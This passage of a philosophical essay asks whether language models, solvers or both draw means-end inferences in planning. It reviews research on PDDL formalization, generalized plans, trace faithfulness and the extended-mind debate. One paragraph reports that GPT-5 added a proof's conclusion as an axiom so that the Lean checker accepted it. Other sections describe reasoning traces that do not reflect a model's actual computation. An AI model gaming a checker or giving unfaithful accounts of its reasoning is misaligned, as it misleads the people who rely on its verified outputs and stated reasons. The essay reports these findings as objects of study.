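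A model can also copy its own plan into PDDL. If it had already planned the newspaper robot's route, it could add a step counter to the domain file that allows the robot to pick up paper 1 only at step 1, paper 2 only at step 2, and so on. The planner would run as usual and return a valid plan, but the model's plan is the only one it could return. None of the 47 hardcoded programs did this, since GPT-OSS wrote all of them in Python.

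Something similar happens with formal proofs. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had models translate logic problems into axioms for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove the conclusion in a separate step. In 59 runs, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself. When models wrote the translation and the proof together, the researchers found no sign that they systematically added the conclusion as an axiom. So when a formal tool accepts a model's output, the tool hasn't necessarily done the reasoning.

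In a partly fixed program, the model makes some of the choices and leaves the rest to the solver. In some of these programs, the model decided in its trace whom to visit and in what order, and the program only calculated the times. In a block-stacking problem, a model might work out which towers satisfy a rule such as "all multiples of 3 in one tower, in ascending order" and write those towers into the goal. The paper also counts this as inheriting a decision, but here the model has worked out the end, and the planner still has to find the means.

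Far more often, the model solves the problem before it writes the solver input, and the solver then solves it again. In one example, GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for Emily, Melissa and Frank, and Frank didn't want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS identified 9:00 to 9:30 in its trace as the only slot that suited all three. Its program then searched every possible starting time and found the same slot.

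In such cases the model may well have drawn an inference, but the system acts on the solver's. Someone might work out a route on a map and then drive wherever the satnav directs them. If the two routes agree, it makes no difference which one the driver follows, but if the satnav picks another road, the car goes that way. The trace's errors show the same dependence. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs gave a correct result, but 32% of the 84 independent programs did. (Having two sufficient sources for one answer causes further trouble if the model and the solver count as a single reasoner.)

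The separation isn't perfect, since 37 of those 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. This would happen if the model misread a constraint before doing anything else, and Amonkar and colleagues found that wrongly defined constraints caused most of the incorrect results in their earlier test.

A model's own solution can also influence how it reads the problem. In the calendar example, GPT-OSS considered two readings of Frank's constraint: his meeting had to either start or end by 9:30. It wrote in the trace that it had already found a unique solution, and chose the stricter reading "to be safe". The program still counts as independent. The choice made no difference here because Melissa was busy from 9:30. With a different calendar, a constraint chosen to suit the model's answer could have ruled out a slot that the solver would otherwise have picked.

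In the remaining traces, the model only encodes the problem. For example, the newspaper robot's formalizer might list who wants a paper, check the names against the domain file and write the goal without considering what the robot should do. Only the solver then works out the means. As far as one can tell from the text, this happened in about half of the PDDL traces and 15% of all traces.

### Taking the values away

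Models often solve the problem before they translate it, perhaps because they need to. The researchers tested this by trying to stop them. They first added warnings to the prompt, each with a worked example of the difference between calculating someone's wages and describing the calculation. The warnings removed about a quarter of the solver-like behavior and left accuracy unchanged. GPT-OSS almost entirely stopped printing finished itineraries, but some of its programs still followed an order of visits that it had chosen in the trace.

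Putting five problems into one prompt, to make solving more laborious, reduced solver-like tokens per problem by 62%. But it also shortened the rest of the reasoning almost as much, and accuracy fell by about six percentage points.

Hiding the values worked far better. The researchers replaced every name, time, place and duration with a placeholder. For example, the model might read that Person2 has meetings from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. They shuffled the placeholders' numbers, so T2 could be later than T3. The program received the actual values only when it ran. Solver-like tokens per problem fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, within the margin of error.

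A model that doesn't know when anyone is busy can't find a free half hour, either in its trace or in an internal process that leaves no text, but it can write a program that finds one. The solving that models usually do beforehand is therefore unnecessary for translating these problems.

Hiding the values provides stronger evidence than the researchers' other finding, that the amount of solving was unrelated to accuracy. In that comparison, programs whose traces contained no solving crashed more often (25% of the time, compared with 12%), so the researchers couldn't rule out that working through a problem helps a model write code that runs. But hiding the values removed nearly all the solving without lowering accuracy, so any such help was unnecessary, at least on the problems where they tried it.

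They tried it with two models, on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, in Python and Z3. They didn't try it in PDDL, and it wouldn't be enough for the newspaper robot. If customer A becomes Person1 and the home base becomes L1, a model can still work out that the robot should pick up two papers before it leaves. The best meeting time depends on the hidden times, but the delivery plan depends on who wants a paper, where the papers are and what the actions require, and changing the names hides none of this. An experimenter would have to withhold the starting state or the goal until the program ran.

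Some planning systems already withhold information from the model in roughly this way. The game-testing model of Balyo and colleagues writes a goal without being given the starting state, and Jiang and colleagues' weaker model translated its block-stacking problems one sentence at a time. Both were accurate. But withholding information can't separate translating from choosing means when the request itself requires a choice. Without information about what the customer wants or what newspapers are good for, a model can't turn the request for football results into `(satisfied a)`.

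### Is the trace a record of what the model did?

Apart from the hidden-value test, this evidence comes largely from reading traces, and a trace may not reflect how the model reached its output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. If changing the trace hardly changes the answer, the trace is weak evidence of the underlying computation. The model might write out solving steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer, or it might find a plan without writing it down.

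There is good evidence that models can write steps they don't need. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze, using traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The models often gave a correct path after a trace that wasn't a valid A\* search. Other models, trained with each maze paired with a trace from a different maze, did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

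The result doesn't carry over to every task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did a similar experiment with arithmetic word problems whose steps a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. But models trained on traces from other problems did well only on short problems, and did little better than guessing on problems longer than any in training. The researchers also point out that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally.

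Larger models write some of the text after they have committed to an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each had committed to an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. On the benchmark they used for planning, agreement ranged from 4% to 37%. Much of the mismatch came from steps written after the model had committed, and replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy.

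A model might therefore recognise a familiar type of problem and fill in neatly ordered steps afterwards. Philosophical accounts disagree about what kind of process inference requires, so this affects whether the model's thinking counts as one. The process matters less for whether the model had found a plan. It had an answer before the program ran, and a correct itinerary through several parts of a city is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Of the complete answers that the researchers could check, only 2% to 13% were wrong, depending on the model.

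The opposite possibility, silent planning, is harder to exclude. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict the answers that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would give to multiple-choice questions. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost as soon as the trace began, long before a reader could. On hard scientific questions, the probes and the reader improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the gap between them shrank by only about half.

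GPT-OSS is also the model that hardly ever wrote out a plan when it formalized block-stacking in PDDL, but it may have had a plan that its traces don't show. A current model may be able to plan a six-action delivery without writing anything down. It is less likely to plan for dozens of blocks this way, because such a plan has many parts that depend on one another, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. The absence of solving from a trace is therefore better evidence that the model didn't plan when the problem is large than when it is small.

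A model may decide whether to use a solver before it writes any reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, in some cases before the trace began. By altering that activity, they reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model then often justified the new decision in its trace. A sentence such as "I'll let the solver handle this" may therefore be poor evidence of why the model left the search to the solver.

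Researchers don't have even this imperfect evidence for Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, because the developers release at most a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out the passages in which the model tried out a plan. The 2,000 traces therefore all came from models with open traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than the best classical planner did, but researchers can't tell how often, if ever, it works out a plan when it writes a problem file. Researchers could still test whether these models, too, can formalize a problem they have no way of solving, because hiding the values doesn't require access to the trace.

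## Who does the inference when the model writes a program that plans?

When a model works out a plan in its trace and a solver then searches anyway, the system acts on the solver's plan. The remaining design, the generalized plan, has no solver. The model writes a program once, and the program then returns the plans. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized plan as a function Φ that maps every problem Π in a given set to a valid plan, Φ(Π) = π. All the problems share one domain file. An ordinary plan gets two papers to A and B on one day, but a generalized plan for Delivery has to work for any number of papers and customers.

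### A program for the newspaper robot

To get such a program, researchers show the model the domain file and a few sample problems, ask for a strategy that would solve all problems of this kind, and then ask for code that follows it. A strategy for Delivery might be to pick up every paper, then visit each customer in turn and hand one over. In Python:

```
def get_plan(papers, customers):
    plan = []
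    for paper in papers:
        plan.append(("pick-up", paper, "home"))
    place = "home"
    for paper, customer in zip(papers, customers):
        plan.append(("move", place, customer))
        plan.append(("deliver", paper, customer))
        place = customer
    return plan
```

Here `papers` lists the papers at the base and `customers` lists the customers in the goal. For two papers and customers A and B, the program returns the same six actions as a solver that guarantees the shortest plan.

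The interpreter executes this code line by line and never compares two candidate actions. The pick-ups come first because the robot can deliver only a paper it is carrying, but no line of the program contains that fact. Whoever wrote the program had to take it into account, so if anything chose the means, it did so before the program ran.

A solver is also a program, and it can also return the same plan every time it gets the same files. But it reads what each action requires and changes, generates alternatives, and discards those that don't lead to the goal. The Delivery program does none of this. Some generalized plans contain branches. GPT-4's program for a hiking domain adds "climb" if the next place is a hill and "walk" if it isn't. But this is like telling a courier, "if the front gate is locked, use the side door". The courier checks whether the gate is locked, but the author of the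 instruction has already decided what to do in either case.

The rule that changed the solver's plan has no effect on this program, which never reads the domain file. If the robot can carry only one paper at a time, the program still returns the old six actions, and the second pick-up is impossible because the robot is already holding paper 1. The program will return plans with this fault until the model or a person rewrites it. It does respond when the end changes, and leaves out B's delivery if B cancels. But a means-end inference must, at minimum, respond both to a change in the end and to a change in an instrumental belief, so the program meets only half of the requirement.

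The program that GPT-4 wrote for Silver and colleagues sends the robot back to the base after every delivery. For two customers that makes eight actions, including an unnecessary last trip back. The program happens to work under the one-paper rule, but it would fail at its fourth action if the robot couldn't return to the base. It also receives the goal as an input but never uses it, so GPT-4 fixed part of the end as well as the means when it wrote the program. The program takes its list of customers from the starting state, which records who wants a paper. If a user asked for a delivery to A alone while B also wanted a paper, the robot would serve both.

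### Programs that search

The model can also write code that leaves the choice of means open. When Silver and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for strategies, it often proposed a search, so they added "without using search" to the prompt. A program that searches is a small solver that picks the actions when it runs. The added words therefore helped determine whether the choice of means happened when the program was written or when it ran.

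Other designs have the model write only part of a search. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes one called Thought of Search, in which the model writes two functions. One lists the states that the possible actions lead to, and the other checks whether a state meets the goal. A standard breadth-first search then tries all sequences of one action, all sequences of two, and so on. The model supplies the content of the instrumental beliefs, much as it does when it writes a domain file. If the robot can no longer carry two papers, someone has to edit the first function, and the search then finds the new route.

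In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write the heuristic for a planner's search. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for block-stacking adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics and 243 with the FF heuristic. A good heuristic contains a lot of knowledge about what brings a goal closer, but the search still compares the alternatives, and a bad heuristic can't make the planner return an invalid plan.

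Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, compared choosing in advance with choosing at run time. Their models wrote heuristics for a search, and also policies, which are programs that return the next action for the current state without searching. Out of 900 problems in ten domains, the policies solved 563, LAMA, a leading planner, solved 557, and search with the model-written heuristics solved 397. But the policies solved every problem in six domains and none in two others, floor-tile painting and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Search solved 32 of the 90 Sokoban problems. A writer can settle the means in advance only if some manageable strategy covers all the cases. Sokoban has no known strategy like that, so something has to compare alternatives for each new puzzle.

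### GPT-4's programs in 2023

Silver and colleagues gave GPT-4 a domain file and two sample problems, and asked for a summary of the domain, then a strategy, then a Python function. Their code ran the function on a few training problems. If it failed, GPT-4 received an error message and could correct the function, up to four times. The final test used larger problems. In Delivery, for instance, the training problems had 9 to 17 objects and the test problems had 70 to 100. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times for each domain, and also tried it without error messages and with every name in the files replaced by a label such as "predicate1":

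| Domain | Test problems solved | Without error messages | With meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest (hike to a destination) | 100% | 62% | 11% |
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Gripper (carry balls between rooms) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ferry (take cars between islands) | 80% | 26% | 0% |
| Heavy (pack a box by weight) | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Spanner (collect wrenches, tighten nuts) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
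| Miconic (take passengers up and down in lifts) | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A program usually solved either all of the test problems or none, so most of these averages reflect how often GPT-4 found a strategy that worked. In Miconic, it often overlooked that there were several buildings, each with its own lift. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to some loose nuts and has to collect wrenches on the way, but GPT-4 tended to assume that the worker could turn back. The interpreter ran the program exactly as written. The plans failed because of GPT-4's mistakes about the domain, which is what we would expect if the means were chosen when it wrote the strategy.

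It is less clear how well GPT-4 fitted its strategies to what the actions allowed. In its published programs for Delivery, Gripper and Ferry, it always moved one item at a time. Ferry requires this because the boat holds one car, but the robot in Gripper has two hands and the robot in Delivery can carry any number of papers. Silver and colleagues had asked for a simple strategy, not short plans, so this was a reasonable choice. GPT-4 rarely passed Spanner, a harder test because the obvious strategy fails.

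### Correcting the strategy before writing the code

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, reasoned that a program can't be right if its strategy is wrong. In their method, the model writes the strategy as pseudocode, a list of numbered steps with phrases such as "for each" and "if". It then follows those steps itself on a few small problems, and a validator program checks the resulting plans. If a plan fails, the model has to explain which step is at fault and why before it revises the strategy. In a domain where trucks and planes carry packages, the model identified that its strategy called for loading a package onto a plane while the package was still inside the truck, and it added a step to unload the truck first. The model later corrects its Python code in a similar way.

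Stein and colleagues tested this on 17 domains. Programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2 solved up to 82% of the test problems on average, compared with 56% for the 2023 procedure. In 14 domains, the best of three runs solved every test problem. These included Miconic and Spanner, so newer models can find a strategy that respects the one-way corridor. The researchers read the fully successful programs and concluded that they solve every problem the benchmark generators can produce.

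The best DeepSeek programs also ran faster than a planner with FF's heuristic on 97% of the problems that both solved, and their plans were on average only 1.1 times as long. A program that doesn't compare alternatives has much less to do, but it can fail on a problem that its writer didn't expect. Stein and colleagues examined three Delivery programs by an older model, GPT-4o. Two of them fail if the robot starts anywhere but the home base, and all three fail if the goal specifies where the robot must end up.

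### Programs with proofs

Reading a program by hand takes an expert, and tests cover only some of the possible problems. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, therefore had GPT-5.6-Sol write generalized plans in Lean, the proof-checking language, and prove that they always work. If `solve(s, g)` is the plan that the program returns for starting state s and goal g, the theorem is:

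*For every permitted s and g, each action in solve(s, g) is possible when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies g.*

Lean accepted a proof for 12 of 13 domains. The exception was Transport, where the program solved every problem in two published test sets but the model couldn't prove that it always would. For Delivery, the program and its proof took 13 minutes. The longest case, a domain about planetary rovers, took 54 minutes. The model classified six of the proofs as too complex to write in one go. When the researchers let it sketch a proof and fill in the parts one by one, it completed five of the six.

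Researchers did some of the work. They took the strategies from the 2025 paper, checked them, revised some, and specified which problems count as permitted, such as those with at least as many wrenches as nuts. Ten of the 13 programs passed their first tests without correction. This mainly shows that GPT-5.6-Sol can implement a good strategy, but doesn't show that it can choose one.

The proofs bear more directly on whether the model takes its premises to support its conclusion, as the taking condition requires. A proof of the theorem shows, in a long series of "this, therefore that" steps, how facts about the actions support the claim that the plan will reach the goal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum associate long series of such steps with explicit taking.

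However, writing a proof can't be enough for inference. Stein and colleagues mention planners that print certificates showing that a problem is unsolvable or that a plan is the shortest possible. Other software can check these certificates, but we wouldn't say that a planner takes one thing to support another just because it prints them.

GPT-5.6-Sol also can't have written each program because it had a proof, since it wrote the program first, from a strategy it was given. If Lean rejected a proof, the code that ran the experiment requested a new proof and left the program unchanged. The Transport program was kept even though its proof never succeeded. At most, the model wrote each program because it already had some grasp of why the strategy works, and a finished proof is indirect evidence of that grasp.

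The 2025 method comes closer to meeting the condition in this respect, although it has no proofs. The model first explains that the package is still in the truck and then changes the strategy, so the explanation could be its reason for the change. When the researchers removed the step in which GPT-4o explains what is wrong with its code, the model's average score fell from 60% to 48%. The explanations therefore seem to affect what the model writes, though a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. A system that dropped any program it couldn't prove correct would come closer still, but Boghossian's version of the condition would exclude that system too, because it excludes all machines.

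### Did the model only remember the strategy?

GPT-4 might have taken its strategies from its training data. If so, someone else chose the means, as when programmers stock an agent's library with ready-made plans. Silver and colleagues think GPT-4 had probably seen the definitions of at least four of their domains, but probably not generalized plans for them.

The researchers invented the Heavy domain, so neither it nor a solution was in the training data. The task is to stack items in a box so that each one rests on something heavier, and the starting state lists only which item in each pair is heavier. GPT-4's successful program repeatedly finds an item that no remaining item outweighs and packs it. Programs from the full procedure solved 60% of the test problems, while those GPT-4 wrote without first producing a summary and a strategy solved 100%. GPT-4 had certainly seen programs that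 sort lists, but it still had to work out that sorting was a means of packing this box.

With meaningless names, GPT-4's score fell to zero on Heavy and to 11% or less on every other domain. It evidently relied on the meanings of words such as "heavier". Those words could have helped it recall a solution or work one out, since even people who had never seen the puzzle would find it easier to pack a box by weight than to satisfy "predicate1". In 2025, Stein and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving seven domains new stories with the same structure. The ferry, for instance, became a squirrel that carries nuts between trees, one at a time. GPT-4o's average stayed at 76% with the new stories and fell to 35% with meaningless names. If it had been retrieving solutions by their wording, the new stories should have lowered its average too. Its score fell in Gripper, from 100% to 67%,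 and in Spanner, from 33% to zero, but rose in the hiking domain, from 33% to 100%.

Newer models depend less on names. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote better heuristics when the files contained only symbols such as "p2" and "o1", and their policies still solved every problem in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner. The same change appears in direct planning. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced names with random strings, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved tasks to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231. Gemini's traces showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so removing the names doesn't rule out recall. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that names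 chosen to mislead strong reasoning models still sharply lower their planning scores, most of all in block-stacking.

In Shea's terms, GPT-4 in 2023 seems to have relied heavily on content-specific computation. Gemini's results are better evidence of a general procedure. Neither model's results fit with merely looking up finished strategies.

### How much do the error messages contribute?

GPT-4's score in Delivery fell from 90% to 10% when it got only one attempt, so the validator arguably did much of the reasoning. Some of its error messages were quite specific. One identified the step at which the robot couldn't pick up a paper because it wasn't at the right place, and included advice to make it true that the robot was there.

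But only about a third of the errors concerned what actions require or whether the plan reached the goal. In the others, the program crashed, ran too long or returned a badly formatted plan, which means much of the help was with Python. Even the specific message left GPT-4 to decide how to meet the missing condition. For instance, the robot could return to the base for the second paper or pick it up before leaving.

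The objection has more force against systems that generate many programs and keep the best. In GenePlan, GPT-4o writes new programs after seeing earlier ones, and a validator checks the plans these programs produce for some training problems. Each program's score is its average plan length, with a large penalty for failures, so lower is better. Programs with better scores are more likely to appear as examples in later prompts, and GenePlan deletes the worst after each round. Across eight domains, the resulting programs scored 0.91 on a standard measure of plan quality, close to the best planners' 0.93.

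This is itself a search, but through programs instead of actions. GPT-4o proposes strategies and their scores determine which are kept, so the model never has to judge which strategy is better. The choice of means still happens before the final program runs, but the model does less of the choosing.

### From a general strategy to today's deliveries

GPT-4 wrote its Delivery program without particular customers to serve. One could argue that, like an expert writing a domain file, it drew no conclusion about what to do, because any conclusion it reached was about deliveries in general and not about A and B.

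Unlike the expert, though, the program's writer has reasoned from a kind of end and claims about actions to a kind of means. Someone who decides in October to take the train to work whenever it snows has already reasoned about means, and on the first snowy morning only has to notice the snow.

Boghossian and Smithies disagree about whether that last step is a further inference in the case of the tennis player's backhand. If it isn't, as Boghossian holds, the strategy already covers A and B, and running the program adds no inference. If Smithies is right that it is a further inference, something has to apply the strategy to A and B, and only the interpreter is there to do it. The interpreter puts A and B into the loop, but it doesn't connect picking up papers with anyone getting one.

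The commuter wants to get to work, but nothing in these experiments suggests that GPT-4 wanted anyone to have a newspaper. Like the engineer who only calculates how to flood the valley, GPT-4 worked out how to achieve an end that someone else might have. The person who runs the program supplies that end. The theorem that GPT-5.6-Sol proved is conditional in the same way, because it covers every permitted problem without implying that anyone should solve one.

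A conclusion drawn this far ahead can also overlook a fact that matters on the day, such as where the robot starts. If it starts at customer B's house, someone planning that day's deliveries would send it to the base first. Two of GPT-4o's three programs instead return a plan that begins with picking up a paper at the base, even though the robot isn't there.

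## Can the inference belong to the model and the solver together?

When a system includes a solver, turning the request into actions takes both the model and the solver, along with the code that connects them. In LLM+P, the model stops after writing a problem file. The solver produces the six actions from that file, but it can't parse "Take a newspaper to customer A and another to customer B." The combined system is therefore a natural candidate for drawing the inference.

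Changing the premises gives this candidate some further support. When an expert limits the robot to one paper at a time, the plan changes although the model writes the same file. When customer B cancels in a message in English, the plan changes too, but only because the model rewrites the goal. The composite system responds to both changes, so it meets the minimal requirement for means-end inference with respect to the user's end, and not just the formal goal in a file.

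Many other arrangements also meet this condition, however. For example, a customer phones a taxi firm to get to the station, and a dispatcher who knows about the roadworks works out the route. The route would change if the destination or the roadworks changed. Most people would still say that the dispatcher worked it out, not a third thinker made up of the dispatcher and the customer. A defender of the composite system needs to explain how a model and a solver are more closely connected than two people on a phone call.

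### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that thinking can include processes outside the head. They compare three ways of judging whether a falling shape will fit a gap in the video game Tetris. One player rotates the shape mentally, another presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and a third, future player has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. The implant seems as much a part of thinking as mental rotation, and the button does the same job as the implant, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. A quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button and about 1,000 in the head.

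The principle behind the example is that we should count a process outside the head as part of someone's thinking if we would count it had it happened inside. The person and the object then form a coupled system, in which each affects the other. The system does worse without the object, just as a person does worse without part of the brain.

Millière and Buckner cite a chess-trained network that appears to look several moves ahead internally. If a language model searched for delivery plans like that, we would count the search as part of its reasoning. Fast Downward does such a search outside the network, and by Clark and Chalmers's principle its location can't disqualify it. But an internal search would presumably use the same states that represent newspapers and customers when the model reads the request, whereas the solver works with labels that mean something only to people. In Clark and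 Chalmers's Tetris example, by contrast, the player sees the same shape however it is rotated.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Several features make the case convincing. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he endorsed it when he wrote it down. (They are less sure that a belief needs the last of these.)

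The philosopher Gertler points out that the argument about beliefs is separate from the argument about processes, and that the latter would cover a calculator that someone always carries. The solver is like that calculator, and the domain file is like Otto's notebook. LLM+P doesn't meet the conditions that the notebook meets, because its model neither writes nor reads the domain file. In PDDLCoder, the model writes, rereads and corrects the file, so the file could hold the model's instrumental beliefs roughly as the notebook holds Otto's. But the arrangement lasts for only one task, and Clark and Chalmers would be much slower to credit Otto with a belief if he had looked up the address once in a guidebook.

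### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue against this view. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that something is part of the thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact with it constantly, but they aren't part of the muscle. Likewise, even if a solver runs every time the model does and the system fails without it, the solver's search may not be part of the model's reasoning.

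For Adams and Aizawa, whether something is part of a cognitive system depends on the nature of the process. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions. The solver's labels have only derived content, so its search alone fails this condition. However, Adams and Aizawa don't require every state in a cognitive process to have non-derived content, only that the process involve some. A process that runs from the user's request to the plan would include the model's internal states, which may have non-derived content if the findings about the Othello network carry over to language. But this argument assumes that the model's reading and the solver's search form a single process, which is what the defender has to show.

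Adams and Aizawa add that the brain processes information on different principles from the devices people use, which is why it can recognise faces and a DVD player can't. A language model, which relies on patterns from a vast amount of text, also works very differently from a planner, which applies explicit rules to the contents of two files. Clark suggested that a broader description, of storing, transforming and retrieving information, might cover both a brain and a notebook. But that description would also cover the taxi customer and the dispatcher, so it can't explain what makes a model and a solver one reasoner.

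Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible and deny only that it actually occurs. Adams and Aizawa's evidence concerns brains and everyday tools, whereas a model and a solver are both software, and engineers could connect them far more closely than by passing text files.

### Doing both jobs in one head

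Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, considers whether a whole can understand what its parts don't. He imagines himself in a room, following English rules for matching one string of Chinese characters with another. His answers to questions in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. According to the "systems reply", he is only one part, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

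A letter in The New York Review of Books complained that Searle's talk of a person and "bits of paper" makes the systems reply sound sillier than it is. According to the letter, the reply distinguishes between levels. A whole can have a property that none of its parts has, and this may hold even if one part carries out every step. Searle objects that this asserts what needs to be proved. He allows that the man who has memorised the rules may contain two subsystems, but says that only the English one has any connection with hamburgers or restaurants, while the Chinese one just puts one squiggle after another.

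We can try the same experiment on LLM+P by having one woman do both the model's job and the planner's. She reads the request, writes the problem file and replaces every name with a label such as "p1". She then follows the planner's search rules without thinking about what the labels stand for, puts the names back and tells the robot what to do. Unlike Searle's man, she understands what goes in and what comes out. People use algebra in much the same way when they turn a question about trains into equations, rearrange the symbols and read off an arrival time. We would ordinarily say that she had worked out the plan.

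An inference can therefore include a stretch of meaningless symbol-handling. But the person in the experiment counts as having drawn the inference because she understands both the request and the plan, and accepts the plan as a way to meet the request. Searle would deny that a language model understands either, since he directs his argument at all computer programs. And even if a model does understand both, the experiment stipulates that one person does the two jobs, so it doesn't show that they belong to one thinker when two separate programs do them.

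### Inference below the level of the person

The solver's search might instead happen inside a larger reasoner without being something the reasoner does. Vision is the standard example. *Unconscious Inference* (Cavanagh, 2025) describes how the visual system rapidly and unconsciously organises input from the eyes into a scene with objects, depth and light. A grey patch could be a white page in shadow or a grey page in sunlight, and the visual system settles on one. If it settles on the white page, we say that the person sees a white page, not that they inferred it.

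In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson traces the terms for this contrast to Dennett, who in 1969 distinguished personal explanations, which concern what a whole person thinks and does, from sub-personal ones, which concern the person's parts. Psychologists had begun to describe parts of people as evaluating or remembering things. Critics compared this to calling the atoms in water wet, and objected that explaining an intelligent person by intelligent parts only postpones the explanation. Dennett replied that those parts can be explained by less and less intelligent parts, until the simplest need no psychological description.

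A solver would fit well into an explanation of this kind. It does one job without access to the request, and its steps, such as checking an action's preconditions, are simpler still. Its search is also isolated in the way that the philosopher Stephen Stich found early vision to be. People can't report the calculations that turn differences in light into edges, or use them in their reasoning. Similarly, the model in LLM+P receives at most the finished plan, never the solver's estimates or abandoned branches.

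The more the search resembles early vision, though, the less the larger reasoner has to do with the inference. Gottlieb and colleagues make this point about language models in general when they argue that a capacity can involve inference that its owner doesn't make, as seeing does. On this reading, the composite system can plan because one of its parts infers, and the inference belongs to that part, the solver.

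A defender can instead compare the solver's search to the brain processes behind a person's own reasoning. When Inga works out that she must leave at ten if she is to reach the museum by eleven, much of what happens in her brain is also hidden from her, but the inference is still hers. One difference from early vision is that she starts from beliefs about the opening time and the length of the walk, which she can also use for other purposes. Early vision starts from measurements of light, about which people have no beliefs.

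In LLM+P, the rule that the robot can deliver only a paper it is carrying is in a file the model never sees, so the solver's search resembles early vision. In PDDLCoder, the model writes such rules itself and could use them to answer other questions about the robot. The search then begins and ends with content available to the model, so it looks more like the hidden workings of an inference that the whole system draws.

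### A chatbot with a library

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) applied the idea of the extended mind to a language model. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. When a user types a question, an app finds the most similar passages and sends them with the question to GPT-3.5. Like Otto, the model relies on an outside store of information, so it might seem to have an extended memory.

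Smart and colleagues found two differences from Otto that made this doubtful. One, which they call the redundancy problem, is that Otto doesn't have the address in his head, but GPT-3.5 already had some information about Clark's work. Without any passages, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. When the prompt told it to play Andy Clark, it identified Otto correctly, still without passages.

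They conclude that the overlap is harmless as long as the model uses the passages the app sends. If Inga looks up an address in her notebook, she is relying on the notebook even if she could have remembered the address. Likewise, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper, whether or not they could have done it in their head.

Strong models have a similar overlap with solvers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, to write problem files for Fast Downward, and compared the pair with larger models that planned alone:

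| | Logistics (deliver packages) | Zenotravel (fly passengers between cities) | Block-stacking with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with solver | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude 4.6 alone | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 56.8% | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5 alone | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |

A solver would help DeepSeek-R1 very little in Zenotravel, but it may help a lot in Logistics. If a coupled system is one that does worse without its outside part, the same model and solver might form a coupled system when planning package deliveries in Logistics but hardly form one when planning passenger flights in Zenotravel. Smart and colleagues' answer avoids this odd result because it depends only on whether the system uses what the outside part supplies. LLM+P always does, because its code passes on the solver's plan and the model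 cannot ignore it.

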